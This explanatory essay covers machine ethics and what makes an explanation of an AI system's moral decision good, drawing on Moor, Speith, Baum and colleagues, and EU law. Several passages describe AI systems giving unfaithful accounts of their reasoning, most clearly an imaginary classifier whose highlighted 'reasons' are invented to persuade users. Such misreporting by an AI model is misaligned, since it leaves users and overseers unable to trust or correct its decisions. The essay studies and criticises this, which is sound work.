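# What counts as a good explanation of an ethical AI system's decisions

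## What is machine ethics, and what does it mean for a system to explain a moral decision?

Machine ethics is the field that designs constraints or reasoning methods so that machines act in morally acceptable ways. It deals with the machine's conduct, such as how a care robot divides its time between patients, or which plan an unmanned aircraft follows when every available plan breaks some rule. The related field of computer ethics deals with how people use computers. Safety engineering is closer to machine ethics, but a cash machine's fixed safeguards can protect customers' accounts without a theory of right and wrong. Machine ethics covers situations where such safeguards are inadequate. As the philosopher Timo Speith points out in *Building Bridges for Better Machines* (2023), this happens when a machine has to work in changing surroundings, on poor information, or where courses of action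 conflict.

Machine ethics often has a modest aim. Speith asks for systems whose behaviour is morally better from a human point of view, even if only slightly, and does not require the machine to be conscious or to understand what a duty is. Others in the field hold that only something with capacities like sentience and autonomy can act morally.

### Four kinds of ethical machine

Much of the field's vocabulary for this disagreement comes from the philosopher James H. Moor's *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007), which distinguishes four kinds of ethical agent. An *ethical impact agent* is any machine whose actions do good or harm, whether or not anyone meant them to. Moor's example is a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An *implicit ethical agent* has moral considerations built into its design, usually as safety features, such as an alarm that warns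 a pilot of the approaching ground. An *explicit ethical agent* applies general principles to many kinds of situation and resolves conflicts between them. Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, which consult three laws before they act, are an example. A *full ethical agent*, typically a normal adult human, can do this too and also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (roughly, thoughts that are about something).

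Moor thought the third kind, explicit agents, was the right target. These agents act from ethics and not merely according to it. He saw no reason in principle why they couldn't exist, though in 2007 he still called them futuristic. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) surveys a handful of working prototypes. One of the earliest was a module that vetoes any lethal action by an autonomous weapon that breaks a stored prohibition.

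Moor acknowledged that his categories are not sharply divided. The difference between an implicit and an explicit agent may be a matter of degree, and an explicit agent need only have principles "or at least act as if it had" them. Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, objects to the whole scheme, arguing that the weaker "agents" are not agents at all. If that is right, we can speak of a robot's reasons only figuratively.

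Moor's fallback, taken from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, was that treating a complicated system *as if* it had beliefs and goals often helps predict what it will do, and one can do this without believing that it has any. This is probably enough for studying explanations, provided that "reason" still has a testable meaning. In that sense, a machine's reason is a consideration that enters into its processing and affects what it does.

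### Three ways of building one

Programmers can write moral principles into a system by hand, which is called the *top-down* approach. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020) describes several examples. The simplest is Jeremy, an early advisory program that implements a version of utilitarianism by recommending whichever action brings the greatest net pleasure to the people affected. Ethan, a later prototype that Dennis and Fisher helped develop, ranks an unmanned aircraft's emergency plans by the principles each would violate.

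In the *bottom-up* approach, developers don't write down principles. They collect people's moral judgements and train a model to reproduce the pattern. Delphi, the best-known case, learned from 1.7 million such annotations, according to *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026). Some systems combine the two approaches. In MedEthEx, an adviser for medical dilemmas, the programmers supplied a set of duties from biomedical ethics, and the program learned from examples which action takes precedence when the duties conflict.

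Hand-written principles tend to do badly when a lot depends on context. Learned judgement copes better there, but it carries over the values of whoever supplied the training examples. The bigger problem for explanation is that a trained network may contain no readable principle that ranked one plan above another, only a very large number of adjusted weights. In Ethan, anyone who can read the code can find that principle.

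Today's language models began as learned systems. They pick up moral vocabulary and judgement from enormous quantities of human writing, and developers then adjust them with human feedback, which rewards the answers people prefer. But *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) cites a finding that models trained this way are capable of "moral self-correction", because they can follow instructions and have learned complex concepts to do with harm. A plain-English instruction can therefore serve partly as a hand-written principle. On balance, these models combine learned and hand-written ethics, though by far the larger share is learned.

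Language models are harder to place in Moor's scheme. They discuss moral principles fluently and will apply them to almost any case a user brings, so they easily fit the "as if" version of an explicit agent. But this fluency doesn't show whether the principles they state also guide their decisions. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) asked models from eight companies about moral processing and ethical guidelines, and it calls the result their "expressed" ethical logic because models may describe themselves in socially desirable ways.

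### What an explanation consists of

Any explanation has something that needs explaining (philosophers call it the *explanandum*) and something that does the explaining (the *explanans*). With machines, it helps to be precise about the explanandum. Speith gives the example of a program that forecasts rain for a day that turns out sunny. The explanandum is the forecast, not the sunny weather, so the explanans has to come from the program, for instance from the steps of reasoning that led it to predict rain. A meteorologist who can follow those steps can check them against what she knows.

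The classic philosophical accounts of scientific explanation mostly leave out the person who receives the explanation. On the oldest of them, an event is explained if a law of nature and the starting conditions together entail it, whether or not anyone follows the derivation. In research on machines, by contrast, explaining is complete only once someone has understood, as Speith reads it. So *explainability* is a system's capacity to give people information from which they come to understand the system or its decisions.

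Whether an explanation produces understanding depends on who is asking for it. Suppose a driverless car hits a wall. A hardware engineer will want to know whether the laser sensor could detect the wall, and a software engineer will want to know whether the collision-avoidance routine ran properly. An insurance agent may need to know only that the car mistook the wall for heavy rain and drove on.

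### Cause, reason and justification

The question "Why did it do that?" is ambiguous, and much of the confusion about machine explanations comes from answering it in the wrong sense. A slightly extended version of an example from Speith separates the senses. A woman eats spinach every day because she believes it is a good source of iron. Speith treats that belief as false, but it is still her reason, because in her view it counts in favor of eating spinach. Philosophers of action call this a *motivating* reason. The fact that vegetables are healthy really does count in favor of eating spinach. That is a *normative* reason, and it would justify her diet even if she had never thought of it. Her habit may also have another kind of cause, such as an old cookbook that gave the wrong figure for spinach's iron content.

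So there are three true answers to why she eats spinach. The cookbook is a cause, the iron is her reason, and the health benefits of vegetables are a justification, an account of why the action was right. Only the answer about iron is a *reason explanation*, one that cites the considerations on which the agent acted. Her belief about iron is also a cause, but most causes of an action are not considerations on which anyone acted.

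People most easily confuse a machine's reasons with its justifications. Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, published two years after his first article, is an example. It proposes testing a robot's moral competence by asking it to justify its decisions. Justifications at least as persuasive as those of good human decision-makers would count as evidence of competence in the area tested. This is a sensible test of whether a robot can produce justifications, but a much weaker test of how it decides, because a program could pass by reaching its verdicts on quite different grounds and then composing excellent defences of them.

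In *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019) want a machine to provide a "rationalisation" in the philosopher Donald Davidson's technical sense, meaning an explanation that gives the reasons for which the system acted. (In everyday English the word means nearly the opposite, a respectable excuse thought up later.) They add that when a decision comes out of a black box, an account reconstructed in hindsight may not reflect the true reasons.

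### Kinds of explanation

*Interpretability* means connecting the processes inside a trained network with concepts that humans can grasp, which has to happen before anyone can give reasons for what the network did. Inside an image classifier, for instance, there are only patterns of activity across artificial neurons. An interpretation might establish that a certain cluster of neurons responds to curves. Explainability is the further work of turning that finding, which an expert can use, into something most other people can use too. Usage varies a good deal. Dyoub and colleagues, for example, treat "explainability", "interpretability" and "comprehensibility" as the same thing, so readers have to check how each paper uses the terms.

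Some systems need little interpreting because their designers chose a form that people can read, such as a short list of rules or a small decision tree (one with thousands of branches is readable only in theory). Their explanations are *built in* and draw on the same rules that produced the decision. A *post-hoc* method extracts an explanation from a finished system that was never meant to give one. It might vary the input a little and record how the output changes, or fit a simple model that imitates the complicated one. The warning from Baum and colleagues applies to post-hoc explanations, which are claims about the system that may be false.

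Explanations also differ in how much they cover. A *local* explanation covers a single decision, such as why a hiring program turned down one applicant, while a *global* explanation covers how the program ranks applicants in general. A correct local explanation can leave the program's general behavior unexplained, since the factor that decided one case may count for very little in the next.

### The robot that turns round

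Baum and colleagues use an imaginary hospital ward as their example. Three patients lie in separate rooms connected by hallways, which also lead to a charging station. A robot looks after the patients. It uses one unit of charge per unit of distance, and once it starts recharging, it does not stop until the battery is full. The patients send it requests, which may be for a glass of water or for resuscitation. Requests are not labeled by urgency, because patients would soon be tempted to mark everything as urgent, so the robot has to estimate urgency from probabilities.

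One night a patient needs resuscitation. The robot enters the room, then turns round and heads back down the hallway towards its charging station. A visitor in the room opposite sees this through the open door, and knows that the robot has moral principles built into it.

The visitor may well conclude that the robot is broken, and could be right. Perhaps the battery gauge reads nearly empty when the battery is full. In that case the robot, like the woman with the spinach, acted on a consideration that would have counted in favour of leaving if it had been correct. Or perhaps the software assigned most of the probability to a request to tidy the room.

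But the robot may have been working as designed. Its designers may have set the penalty for a flat battery higher than the reward for saving a life, in which case "callous" fairly describes the design, if not the machine. Or the battery may have had too little charge to complete a resuscitation, so staying would have helped nobody. The visitor would have seen the same movements in every case. Footage from a camera over the door would not show which explanation was right, since it would record only what the visitor saw.

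Another possible reason for leaving, and the one Baum and colleagues had in mind when they invented the ward, is that the robot has enough charge to resuscitate this patient but not to get back to the charging station afterwards, and other patients will probably need resuscitating later. With suitable numbers, leaving has the higher expected value. Baum and colleagues think the robot should stay and save this patient, and they doubt that people who saw it leave would ever trust it, but they allow that some ethicists may disagree. So a visitor who somehow learned that this was the robot's reason would still have to work out whether it was a good one.

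## What are explanations of machine decisions for?

When the visitor on the hospital ward asks why the robot left, she is worried about whether the patient she came to see is safe with it. People usually ask for explanations with some further purpose like this.

*What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster and colleagues, 2021) reviews more than a hundred publications on the uses of explainability. It identifies 29 *desiderata*, or things that somebody wants from a system, including safety, fairness, privacy and scientific insight. Most of the publications only asserted that explanations help. For morality, the review lists sixteen works that claim explanations help to check or improve a system's compliance with moral standards, and none that tested the claim.

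They also propose a model of how an explanation could help. A method for explaining the system produces information, which someone uses to understand the system better. That understanding then affects how far the system satisfies that person's desideratum.

Suppose the ward robot logs the considerations that affected its decisions, and a routine turns the log into a sentence saying that the battery held enough charge to resuscitate this patient but not to get back to the charging station. The routine is the method, and the sentence is the information it produces. A nurse who reads it may realise that the robot leaves whenever a job would leave it with too little charge to return. That realisation is understanding, because it lets her predict when the robot will leave again. It also meets her original need, which was to know when she has to stay close by.

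Each of these steps can fail, and circumstances affect the last two. A nurse in a hurry may not understand a sentence that would be clear to her if she had more time, and technical detail that helps an expert can confuse a beginner. Whether understanding satisfies a desideratum depends, among other things, on what is at stake and how the decision turned out. Langer and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanatory information affected how fair people considered a decision, but only when the outcome had violated their expectations.

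The model is useful mainly for finding out what went wrong. If the nurse still doesn't know when to stay close, the sentence may have been too technical for her. Or she may have understood it but it was about the wrong thing, in which case simpler wording won't help.

### Who wants what

Langer and colleagues sort a system's *stakeholders*, the people with an interest in it, into five classes. *Users* work with the system's output, as a doctor does with a recommended diagnosis, and want to know when to rely on it. *Developers* want to verify that the system works as they intended. *Affected parties* are the people the decisions are about, such as patients, job applicants and defendants, and they care most about fairness. *Deployers*, such as a hospital manager who decides to bring in the system, want acceptance, because a machine that the staff refuse to use is a waste of money even if it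 works well. *Regulators*, who here include ethicists and lawyers as well as politicians, want accountability, which means being able to identify who is to blame when something goes wrong.

These classes are rough, and one person can belong to several, but they help explain why the engineers and the insurance agent needed different accounts of the same car crash. On the ward, a developer might want the software's probability estimates, while the patient's family would want to know whether the robot treated their father as it would have treated anyone else.

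The wants can also conflict. In an earlier experiment, Langer and others gave participants extra information about an automated system for selecting staff. The participants found the system more transparent but accepted it less. That result would have pleased a regulator who had asked for transparency, but not a company trying to introduce the system. Explanations can also help people cheat. Applicants who understand how a selection test works can game it, so that it no longer picks out suitable applicants. Similarly, a robot on the ward that explained exactly how it estimates urgency would teach patients what to say to make it come sooner.

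Not every want deserves to be satisfied. A passenger may want a driverless car to protect its passengers at the expense of everyone else on the road, but Langer and colleagues point out that this preference need not be ethically or legally justified.

### Being fair and being known to be fair

A system can satisfy a desideratum such as fairness in two ways. It satisfies fairness *substantially* if it is fair. It satisfies fairness *epistemically*, for a particular person, if that person is in a position to tell whether and how far the system is fair. Langer and colleagues hold that explanations can contribute to epistemic satisfaction for every desideratum, but to substantial satisfaction only in some cases.

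Autonomy is one of those cases. Understanding a recommendation helps a doctor judge how much freedom it leaves her, and also makes her decision freer. By contrast, explaining a robot's decision does not by itself make the robot comply with moral principles. If the ward robot left because of its callous design, a good explanation reveals this, but the robot will behave the same way until somebody changes the numbers.

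Even so, finding the fault is often the hard part. Speith retells a case in which a system predicted that patients with asthma were less likely than others to die of pneumonia. Its training data contained that pattern because hospitals had watched asthmatic patients more closely, so fewer of them died. If the ward robot used such predictions to decide whom to visit first, it would visit a high-risk group last. A developer who learns what the prediction depends on can correct it.

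It follows that an explanation can do its job by delivering bad news. If it lets an applicant see that a hiring system is unfair, it has served her desire for fairness as well as an explanation can. (This is the idea behind assessability, the criterion that an explanation should let someone judge whether a given desideratum is met.)

### Why a good explanation may lower trust

Deployers often hope that explanations will make people trust their systems, but users need *calibrated trust*, which rises and falls with how well the system works. A nurse who trusts a hospital robot too little will follow it around and interfere, so the hospital gains little from having it. A nurse who trusts it too much won't notice when it leaves a dying patient.

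People who know little about a system tend not to know where it may fail, such as in crowded surroundings or when a sensor picks up a lot of noise. Someone who comes to understand the system learns about these conditions and may trust it less. In the terms of the last section, her desire to trust the system is then better satisfied epistemically, because she can tell how much trust it deserves, but less well satisfied substantially, because she trusts it less.

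Speith counts the drop in trust as an advantage, arguing that raising people's trust without justification is not morally desirable. This seems right, though an explanation can also justify more trust. If the robot left because its battery really was too low to complete a resuscitation, the visitor who learns this has a reason to trust it more than she did when she watched it roll away. Experiments on whether explanations calibrate trust in practice have had mixed results. Either way, increased trust is evidence of a good explanation only if the system deserved that trust.

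### Herbert, April and the responsibility gap

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) give an unusually detailed argument for accountability as a purpose of explanation in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. They start with a human resources manager, Herbert, who turns down a job applicant, April, because she is a Black woman. April can rightly blame Herbert, and the law may punish him. Suppose instead that his company uses a fully automated hiring system, which ranks April last for the same reason. April suffers the same harm, but it is hard to say who is responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this kind of situation a *responsibility gap* in 2004.

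Baum and colleagues give two reasons to close the gap. The first is about incentives, since people who can be blamed for a decision are more likely to take care over it. The second is about justice. They compare April with Berta, the victim of a natural disaster. If nobody is responsible for what happened to April, she is morally in the same position as Berta, which seems wrong because many people helped set up the system that harmed April. A critic might reply that April needs only someone who will explain the decision and regret it. Baum and colleagues agree that this would help, but think she should also be able to resent someone and demand amends. They leave the point open to debate, and readers who don't share their intuition will probably find the argument from incentives more persuasive.

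The developers or buyers of a system are sometimes to blame when it goes wrong. But so many people contribute to a system that it can be hard to find one who was at fault, and a well-tested system can still go wrong when unusual features combine. Developers often can't test for bias against a group because the data don't record who belongs to it. Even the least biased system that anyone could have built may treat a few applicants unfairly, and then its makers don't deserve blame, because they did nothing wrong.

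Baum and colleagues therefore want a *human in the loop*, a person who receives the system's recommendation and makes the decision herself. They allow exceptions, since a driverless car may have no time to hand over control in an emergency, and nobody needs to take the blame for a bad film recommendation. But in a case like April's, they would return the decision to Herbert and use the system to advise him.

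### What Herbert has to know

Putting a person in charge isn't enough to make that person responsible. Philosophers widely accept an *epistemic condition* on responsibility, meaning a condition to do with knowledge. In the version Baum and colleagues use, an agent is morally responsible for an action only if she has sufficient epistemic access to it. At a minimum, she must be in a position to know the action under the relevant descriptions.

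For example, a woman flips a switch to turn on the light and, through a freak combination of circumstances she could not have foreseen, electrocutes her neighbour. Her single action has several true descriptions: she flipped a switch, turned on a light, and electrocuted her neighbour. She was in a position to know the first two but had no way of knowing the third, so she isn't directly responsible for electrocuting anyone.

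Herbert can be in the same position. Suppose the system recommends rejecting April because it is biased against Black women, and Herbert follows the recommendation. A trustworthy body has accredited the system, so he has good reason to think it unbiased, and his ignorance is not his fault. He knows that he is rejecting April but is in no position to know that he is discriminating against her, so he isn't responsible for the discrimination. The responsibility gap therefore remains even though the company has put a human in the loop.

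An explanation would change this. If Herbert learns that the system marked April down for her race, he knows what he would be doing by agreeing. The real case is likely to be less clear, because the system may have relied on April's university, hobbies and postcode. Even then, Herbert may notice that the university is historically Black and that the postcode is in a mainly Black neighbourhood. He can check how the system ranked similar candidates from elsewhere. Baum and colleagues claim only that an explanation makes it easier for Herbert to meet the epistemic condition, not that it guarantees he will find the bias.

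### When Herbert and the system disagree

In a second version of the story, Herbert has read the top ten applications himself and put April among his best three. She has more relevant experience than most, earned excellent grades at Yale, speaks a useful foreign language and has worked abroad. These are good but not conclusive reasons for his choice. The system leaves her out of its top three and gives no explanation.

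Herbert may be right, and the system may have a bug or a bias. Or the system may have detected something he missed. Perhaps applicants with this combination of strengths tend to leave quickly for better jobs, so the strengths that impressed Herbert are together a reason not to hire her. Everything he can see is consistent with both possibilities. He doesn't know the system's reasons, so he can't weigh them against his own, and his decision will be arbitrary whichever way he goes.

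Herbert can't direct his decision towards any goal that depends on how good a candidate April is. Even if he secretly wanted to damage the company by hiring somebody unsuitable, he wouldn't know whether to choose her. Baum and colleagues conclude that he lacks access to his own decision in an especially serious way, and so is not directly responsible for it.

They then present a dilemma about combining a human decision-maker with an unexplained system. If the two agree, or if the human has conclusive reasons, the recommendation changes nothing and the system is pointless. If they disagree and the human's reasons are inconclusive, the recommendation could improve the decision, but it also takes away the human's responsibility, which was the reason for involving a human. A suitable explanation resolves the dilemma because it lets Herbert compare the system's reasons with his own.

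Baum and colleagues accept that Herbert can sometimes rely on track records and trust whichever of the two has been right more often. But the records may be equally good, and in hiring it is hard to establish a record at all, since nobody finds out how the rejected candidates would have done.

The second half of the dilemma is stronger than the first. Agreement from an independent and fairly reliable source can justify more confidence, as when a second doctor gives the same diagnosis, and it may save Herbert a third reading of the file. Even a disagreement without an explanation is of some use, because it tells him which applications to look at again. So a system that doesn't explain its decisions can still be useful. But it can't help Herbert settle a close disagreement, and on that point the argument seems sound.

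### What kind of explanation would help him

Herbert needs an explanation that shows him where his assessment differs from the system's. Baum and colleagues think there are two possibilities. The assessments may differ on the facts, for instance because Herbert has misread April's work history, or only on how those facts bear on the decision.

The second kind can get complicated. Suppose that April's mother bribed Yale to admit her, and that both Herbert and the system know this. The system therefore gives her Yale degree no value, and also counts the bribe directly against her as evidence of poor character. Herbert, who has low morals, agrees that the degree is now worth nothing, but he counts the bribe in April's favour because he thinks a family with that much money and so few scruples could be an asset to the company.

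Now suppose Herbert gets a *counterfactual* explanation, which describes what would have happened if something had been different: the system would have recommended April if her mother had not paid the bribe. This is true, and he can learn from it that the bribe mattered, but not whether the bribe cancelled a reason for hiring her, was itself a reason against, or both. He agrees with the system about one of these and not the other. A reason explanation would give the role and strength of each consideration, so he could see what he was disagreeing with. It might persuade him that he was wrong about the bribe. If he overrides the system anyway, he will understand what he is doing, and April's rivals will know that he is to blame.

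All this depends on the explanation being true. As Baum and colleagues stress, it has to give the reasons that contributed to the recommendation. A made-up explanation could leave Herbert worse off than none, because he would believe he had resolved the disagreement when he had only compared his reasons with invented ones.

### Is explainability the wrong goal?

Several philosophers think that the demand for explainable machines is a mistake. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on who or what made it. He demands an explanation when his daughter hits her brother, but doesn't mind when she suddenly starts dancing and can't say why. Requiring explanations from all AI would hold back useful systems whose decisions do no harm, such as AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players without giving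 reasons for its moves.

Most of this is right, and defenders of explainability can accept it. Langer and colleagues themselves tie the need for explanation to a particular stakeholder in a particular situation. In *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, Cheon (2025) proposes treating explicability as a *prima facie* duty, one that holds unless a weightier consideration overrides it. Even a weak reason would then excuse a Go program from that duty.

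Robbins is less convincing about which systems are harmless. He describes software that listens to emergency calls and alerts the operator when the caller's words suggest a cardiac arrest. It recognised 93% of cases, against 73% for human operators, and was about 30 seconds faster. He argues that it cannot cause harm. If it misses a cardiac arrest, that is regrettable, but the same thing would have happened without it. This assumes that the operator pays no attention to the software's silence. An operator who has come to rely on it may dismiss a suspicion that she would otherwise have acted on. The software may well be worth having all the same, but the case for it is that it saves more lives than it costs, which is a different claim from its being harmless. (Robbins does grant that it would be very difficult to establish that any particular algorithm carries no risk.)

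His last objection, the catch in his title, is that an explanation helps us check a decision only if we already know which considerations are acceptable. But if we know that, he argues, we can write them into an ordinary program and don't need machine learning. He therefore concludes that machine learning should not be used for decisions that require an explanation, such as refusing someone a loan, which is a stricter position than many of his opponents take.

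Knowing which considerations are acceptable is far from knowing how to decide. Herbert knows that race must not count and that experience should. He doesn't know how much weight to give a foreign language, or whether some combination of strengths predicts an early departure, but a system that has learned from thousands of careers might. People can also recognise a bad reason when they see one without being able to list all the good ones in advance. The catch has more force where the acceptable principles can be written down in order of priority, as they were for the emergency plans of an unmanned aircraft. In such cases the advice is good and amounts to the top-down approach to machine ethics.

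The philosopher Maya Krishnan objects instead that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people want it only as a means to something else. She thinks it would be better to name that goal and look for the most direct way to reach it. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) sets out the three goals she considers. If the goal is to justify relying on the system's output, she argues, the system's reliability is enough. Preventing discrimination requires only statistics about who gets which outcome and techniques for correcting bias, which also work on opaque systems. Someone like Herbert, who has to reconcile his own judgement with the machine's, needs to know only which features the machine considered.

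Krishnan's general point is sound, and it fits the model of Langer and colleagues, in which an explanation is also only a means to other goals. The dispute is over whether her substitutes for explanation work. On reliability, Buijsman replies that an accurate system does not ensure accurate decisions when a person makes the final decision, because people follow good advice too little and bad advice too much. That argument is about performance, and the other two goals bear more directly on explanation.

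Statistics are the better tool for finding discrimination across thousands of decisions, since an explanation of April's case alone wouldn't show a pattern. But statistics can't reveal bias against a group that the data don't identify, and overall figures can look fine while a small subgroup does badly. April also can't learn from them whether she was discriminated against, because that requires knowing what counted against her.

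The bribery case is already a counterexample when it comes to reconciling two judgements, because Herbert knew that the system had considered the bribe but not what part it had played. Buijsman adds that in experiments, showing people how important each feature had been generally didn't help them rely on the system more wisely. He takes this as a sign that such methods haven't yet given anyone much understanding. That is a fair reading, but it should also concern those who share his position, because if the available explanations don't produce understanding, they can't yet deliver the benefits that depend on it.

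Speith answers the related objection that researchers would do better to work directly on fairness or safety than on explainability. He replies that explainability research has already exposed many biased systems, and that no other method looks nearly as promising for responsibility. The first reply isn't decisive, since statistical audits might have exposed the same systems. The second is stronger. Engineers could in principle make a system fair without anyone understanding how it works, but Herbert's responsibility depends on what he is in a position to know, and improving the system won't change that unless it also informs him.

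Buijsman ends up accepting much of the criticism. He argues that the final decision has to be explicable. A company may use an opaque system for support, as long as people can explain the decision without appealing to the system's output. It should avoid having the machine effectively decide while a person checks the result. This would rule out giving Herbert a ready-made ranking to approve.

### The right to an explanation

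So far the explanation has gone mainly to Herbert. Robbins thinks he is the right person to receive it, at least if the purpose is to keep a human in control. A loan applicant who is told that her debt-to-income ratio counted against her probably won't know whether it was high enough to justify a refusal, but a loan officer would. Cheon argues that explanations support both the autonomy of the person who makes the decision and the justified trust of the person who receives it.

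People affected by a decision can also use an explanation to contest it. Buijsman points out that different complaints need different information. If the company has April's work history wrong, she only needs to see the data it used. But if she accepts the data and objects to what the company concluded from it, she needs to know the reasoning. He also collects arguments that explanations matter even when they don't improve the results, because people should be able to speak up for themselves and plan their lives around the rules that govern them.

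Whether the law should require explanations is a separate question. In *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, Babic and Cohen argue against the growing consensus that it should, because current methods often fail to provide what would justify requiring them. European law has nevertheless moved towards a requirement. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right of access to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. Scholars disagreed for years over whether this amounted to a right to an explanation.

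The EU Court of Justice settled much of that dispute on 27 February 2025, in *Dun and Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. She asked how the credit agency had reached that result. The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her personal data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation would be enough. If the agency believes an answer would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the customer may see.

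The Court tied this right to the customer's ability to contest the decision. The phrase "actually applied" is important here because a plausible account that had nothing to do with how the agency produced her rating would give her the wrong thing to argue against. The Court also suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, and it has the weakness Herbert encountered with the bribe. It would show the customer which of her data made the difference, and perhaps which to correct, but it might not tell her what role the data had played.

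Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, extends the idea to decisions people make with a machine's help. It covers most uses the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring and credit scoring. Someone subject to such a decision can ask the deployer for an explanation if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must give a clear and meaningful account of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

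April could use this article against Herbert's company, but it may give her less than she hopes. The company might describe the system's *role* by saying only that it supplied a ranking, which Herbert then followed. April would learn why the system ranked her low only if the "main elements of the decision" included the system's reasons, and the wording doesn't clearly require that. Under the Act as adopted, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, however, the European Commission proposed postponing the main obligations for high-risk systems, so anyone relying on the article should check the current text of the Act.

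## What makes an explanation of a moral decision good?

The phone customer in *Dun and Bradstreet Austria* was entitled to an explanation that she could follow, that described the procedure actually applied to her data, and that helped her contest the result. Speith argues on philosophical grounds for nearly the same three requirements, first in *How to Evaluate Explainability?* (2022) and at greater length in his dissertation.

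*Comprehensibility* means the person addressed can understand the explanation. *Fidelity* means the explanation accurately describes the process that produced the decision. Speith allows an explanation to omit or simplify details, but "outright lies should never be told". *Assessability* means the explanation lets someone judge whether the system satisfies a given desideratum, so an explanation can help someone judge the system's safety but be useless for judging its fairness.

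His basic argument for the criteria is that explanations of machines are supposed to produce understanding. Information that nobody can follow won't do that, and false information produces misunderstanding. The information also has to bear on the person's desideratum, because even clear and true information may have nothing to do with what she wanted to find out.

### Trust, responsibility and fairness

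Speith adds three arguments, each based on something people widely want. One is about trust, and it supports all three criteria. Driverless cars could prevent many accidents, but he cites research suggesting that people would not trust the kinds of car expected to prevent the most. People need justified trust, and an explanation that nobody understands can't justify it. A system that lies about its decisions isn't trustworthy, even if it otherwise works properly. The explanation also has to help people tell whether the system is working properly.

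The argument from responsibility starts with a neural network that predicts whether a patient will die within three to twelve months. Patients receive a palliative care recommendation based on this prediction. A doctor who can't understand or evaluate the recommendation is in Herbert's position, so Speith concludes that explanations must be comprehensible and assessable. He could have added fidelity, since invented reasons wouldn't help the doctor either.

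To show what fairness requires of an explanation, Speith imagines a version of the story in which April is a weak candidate and two hiring systems both rank her last. One does so because she has no work experience and poor grades, the other because she is Black and a woman. If April really is the least qualified applicant, last place is correct in both cases, but only the first system treated her fairly. To find out which system she faced, she needs an explanation that gives the real reason and lets her judge it. Speith therefore derives fidelity and assessability from fairness. Comprehensibility also follows if April is to do the judging herself.

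An audit would soon tell the systems apart. If auditors submitted an application from a highly qualified Black woman, the biased system would presumably rank her last too. But a correct verdict in one case is no evidence of a fair reason in that case. Speith thinks each case matters even when tests have reasonably ruled out bias overall.

### The honest merchant

Immanuel Kant described a merchant who treats his customers honestly because he worries about his reputation. Baum, Köhl and Schmidt use this example to distinguish reliability from trustworthiness in *Two Challenges for CI Trustworthiness and How to Address Them* (2017; "CI" stands for computational intelligence). The merchant's customers can rely on him, but he isn't trustworthy, because his motive is self-interest. The difference could matter in practice if a traveller came into the shop who knew nobody in town and would never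 return. A long record of honest sales to regular customers would not show how the merchant would treat her.

The same paper gives a simpler example that doesn't involve morality, in which a program turns the list 5, 3, 0 into 0, 3, 5. The program may be sorting the numbers by size or reversing the list. If every test list runs from largest to smallest, both explanations fit all the results. A list such as 3, 5, 0 distinguishes the two explanations, because sorting gives 0, 3, 5 and reversing gives 0, 5, 3. Baum, Köhl and Schmidt call this problem *explanatory underdetermination*. The problem is much worse with a hiring system, because nobody has a full specification of what a good applicant is, so nobody knows which test would be decisive.

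Speith doubts that more testing could settle the matter completely. Testers can't try everything if even one input has infinitely many possible values, and two different processes might agree on every input anyway. In that extreme case, the difference would still matter under Kant's moral theory, but probably not to someone who cares only about consequences. In practice, testers see only a small sample of cases, so the reason for a decision is useful evidence about the rest.

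### Failing one criterion at a time

None of the three criteria guarantees another. Speith gives an example of an explanation that fails only on comprehensibility. A robot that has just resuscitated a patient reports that the patient's heart was "in critical status A-78ZB" and that regulation BS-Z200-9 required an attempt at resuscitation. The report is accurate, and a doctor could use it to check that the robot followed the rules. But it is gibberish to the patient, who needs to hear that he had a heart attack and that the robot therefore tried to resuscitate him.

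*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes an imaginary case that fails only fidelity. A program classifies texts and highlights parts of each text as the supposed basis for its answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing than the punctuation, so they accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones. The explanations are easy to read and help people assess accuracy, but everything they imply about the program's reasoning is false.

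Suppose a company tells April that she came last because her score was the lowest. This explanation is true and she understands it perfectly, but it fails on assessability because it gives her no information about whether the score was fair.

Comprehensibility and assessability are harder to separate when the same person has to understand and judge the reason for a decision. Baum, Köhl and Schmidt imagine a hiring system that has discovered a property of ideal employees, "blagh", for which humans have no concept. The system can truthfully report that the top applicant has blagh, but nobody can judge whether that is a fair reason for hiring her without understanding what blagh is.

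### Why permissibility is no longer on the list

The 2017 paper proposed a different set of criteria: accuracy, graspability and *permissibility*. Accuracy and graspability correspond closely to fidelity and comprehensibility. An explanation is permissible if the action, as explained, violates no moral or practical requirement. The practical requirements come from the system's purpose, so a hiring system that ranked applicants alphabetically would violate one.

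This criterion depends on the decision as well as the explanation. If the biased system truthfully reports that it ranked April last because she is a Black woman, its explanation is impermissible, but it is also the explanation she needs. Speith therefore replaced this criterion with assessability. He notes that the earlier paper was about what makes a system trustworthy, and a trustworthy system has to act for permissible reasons. His own subject is the quality of the information a system gives, which can be excellent even if the system itself is terrible.

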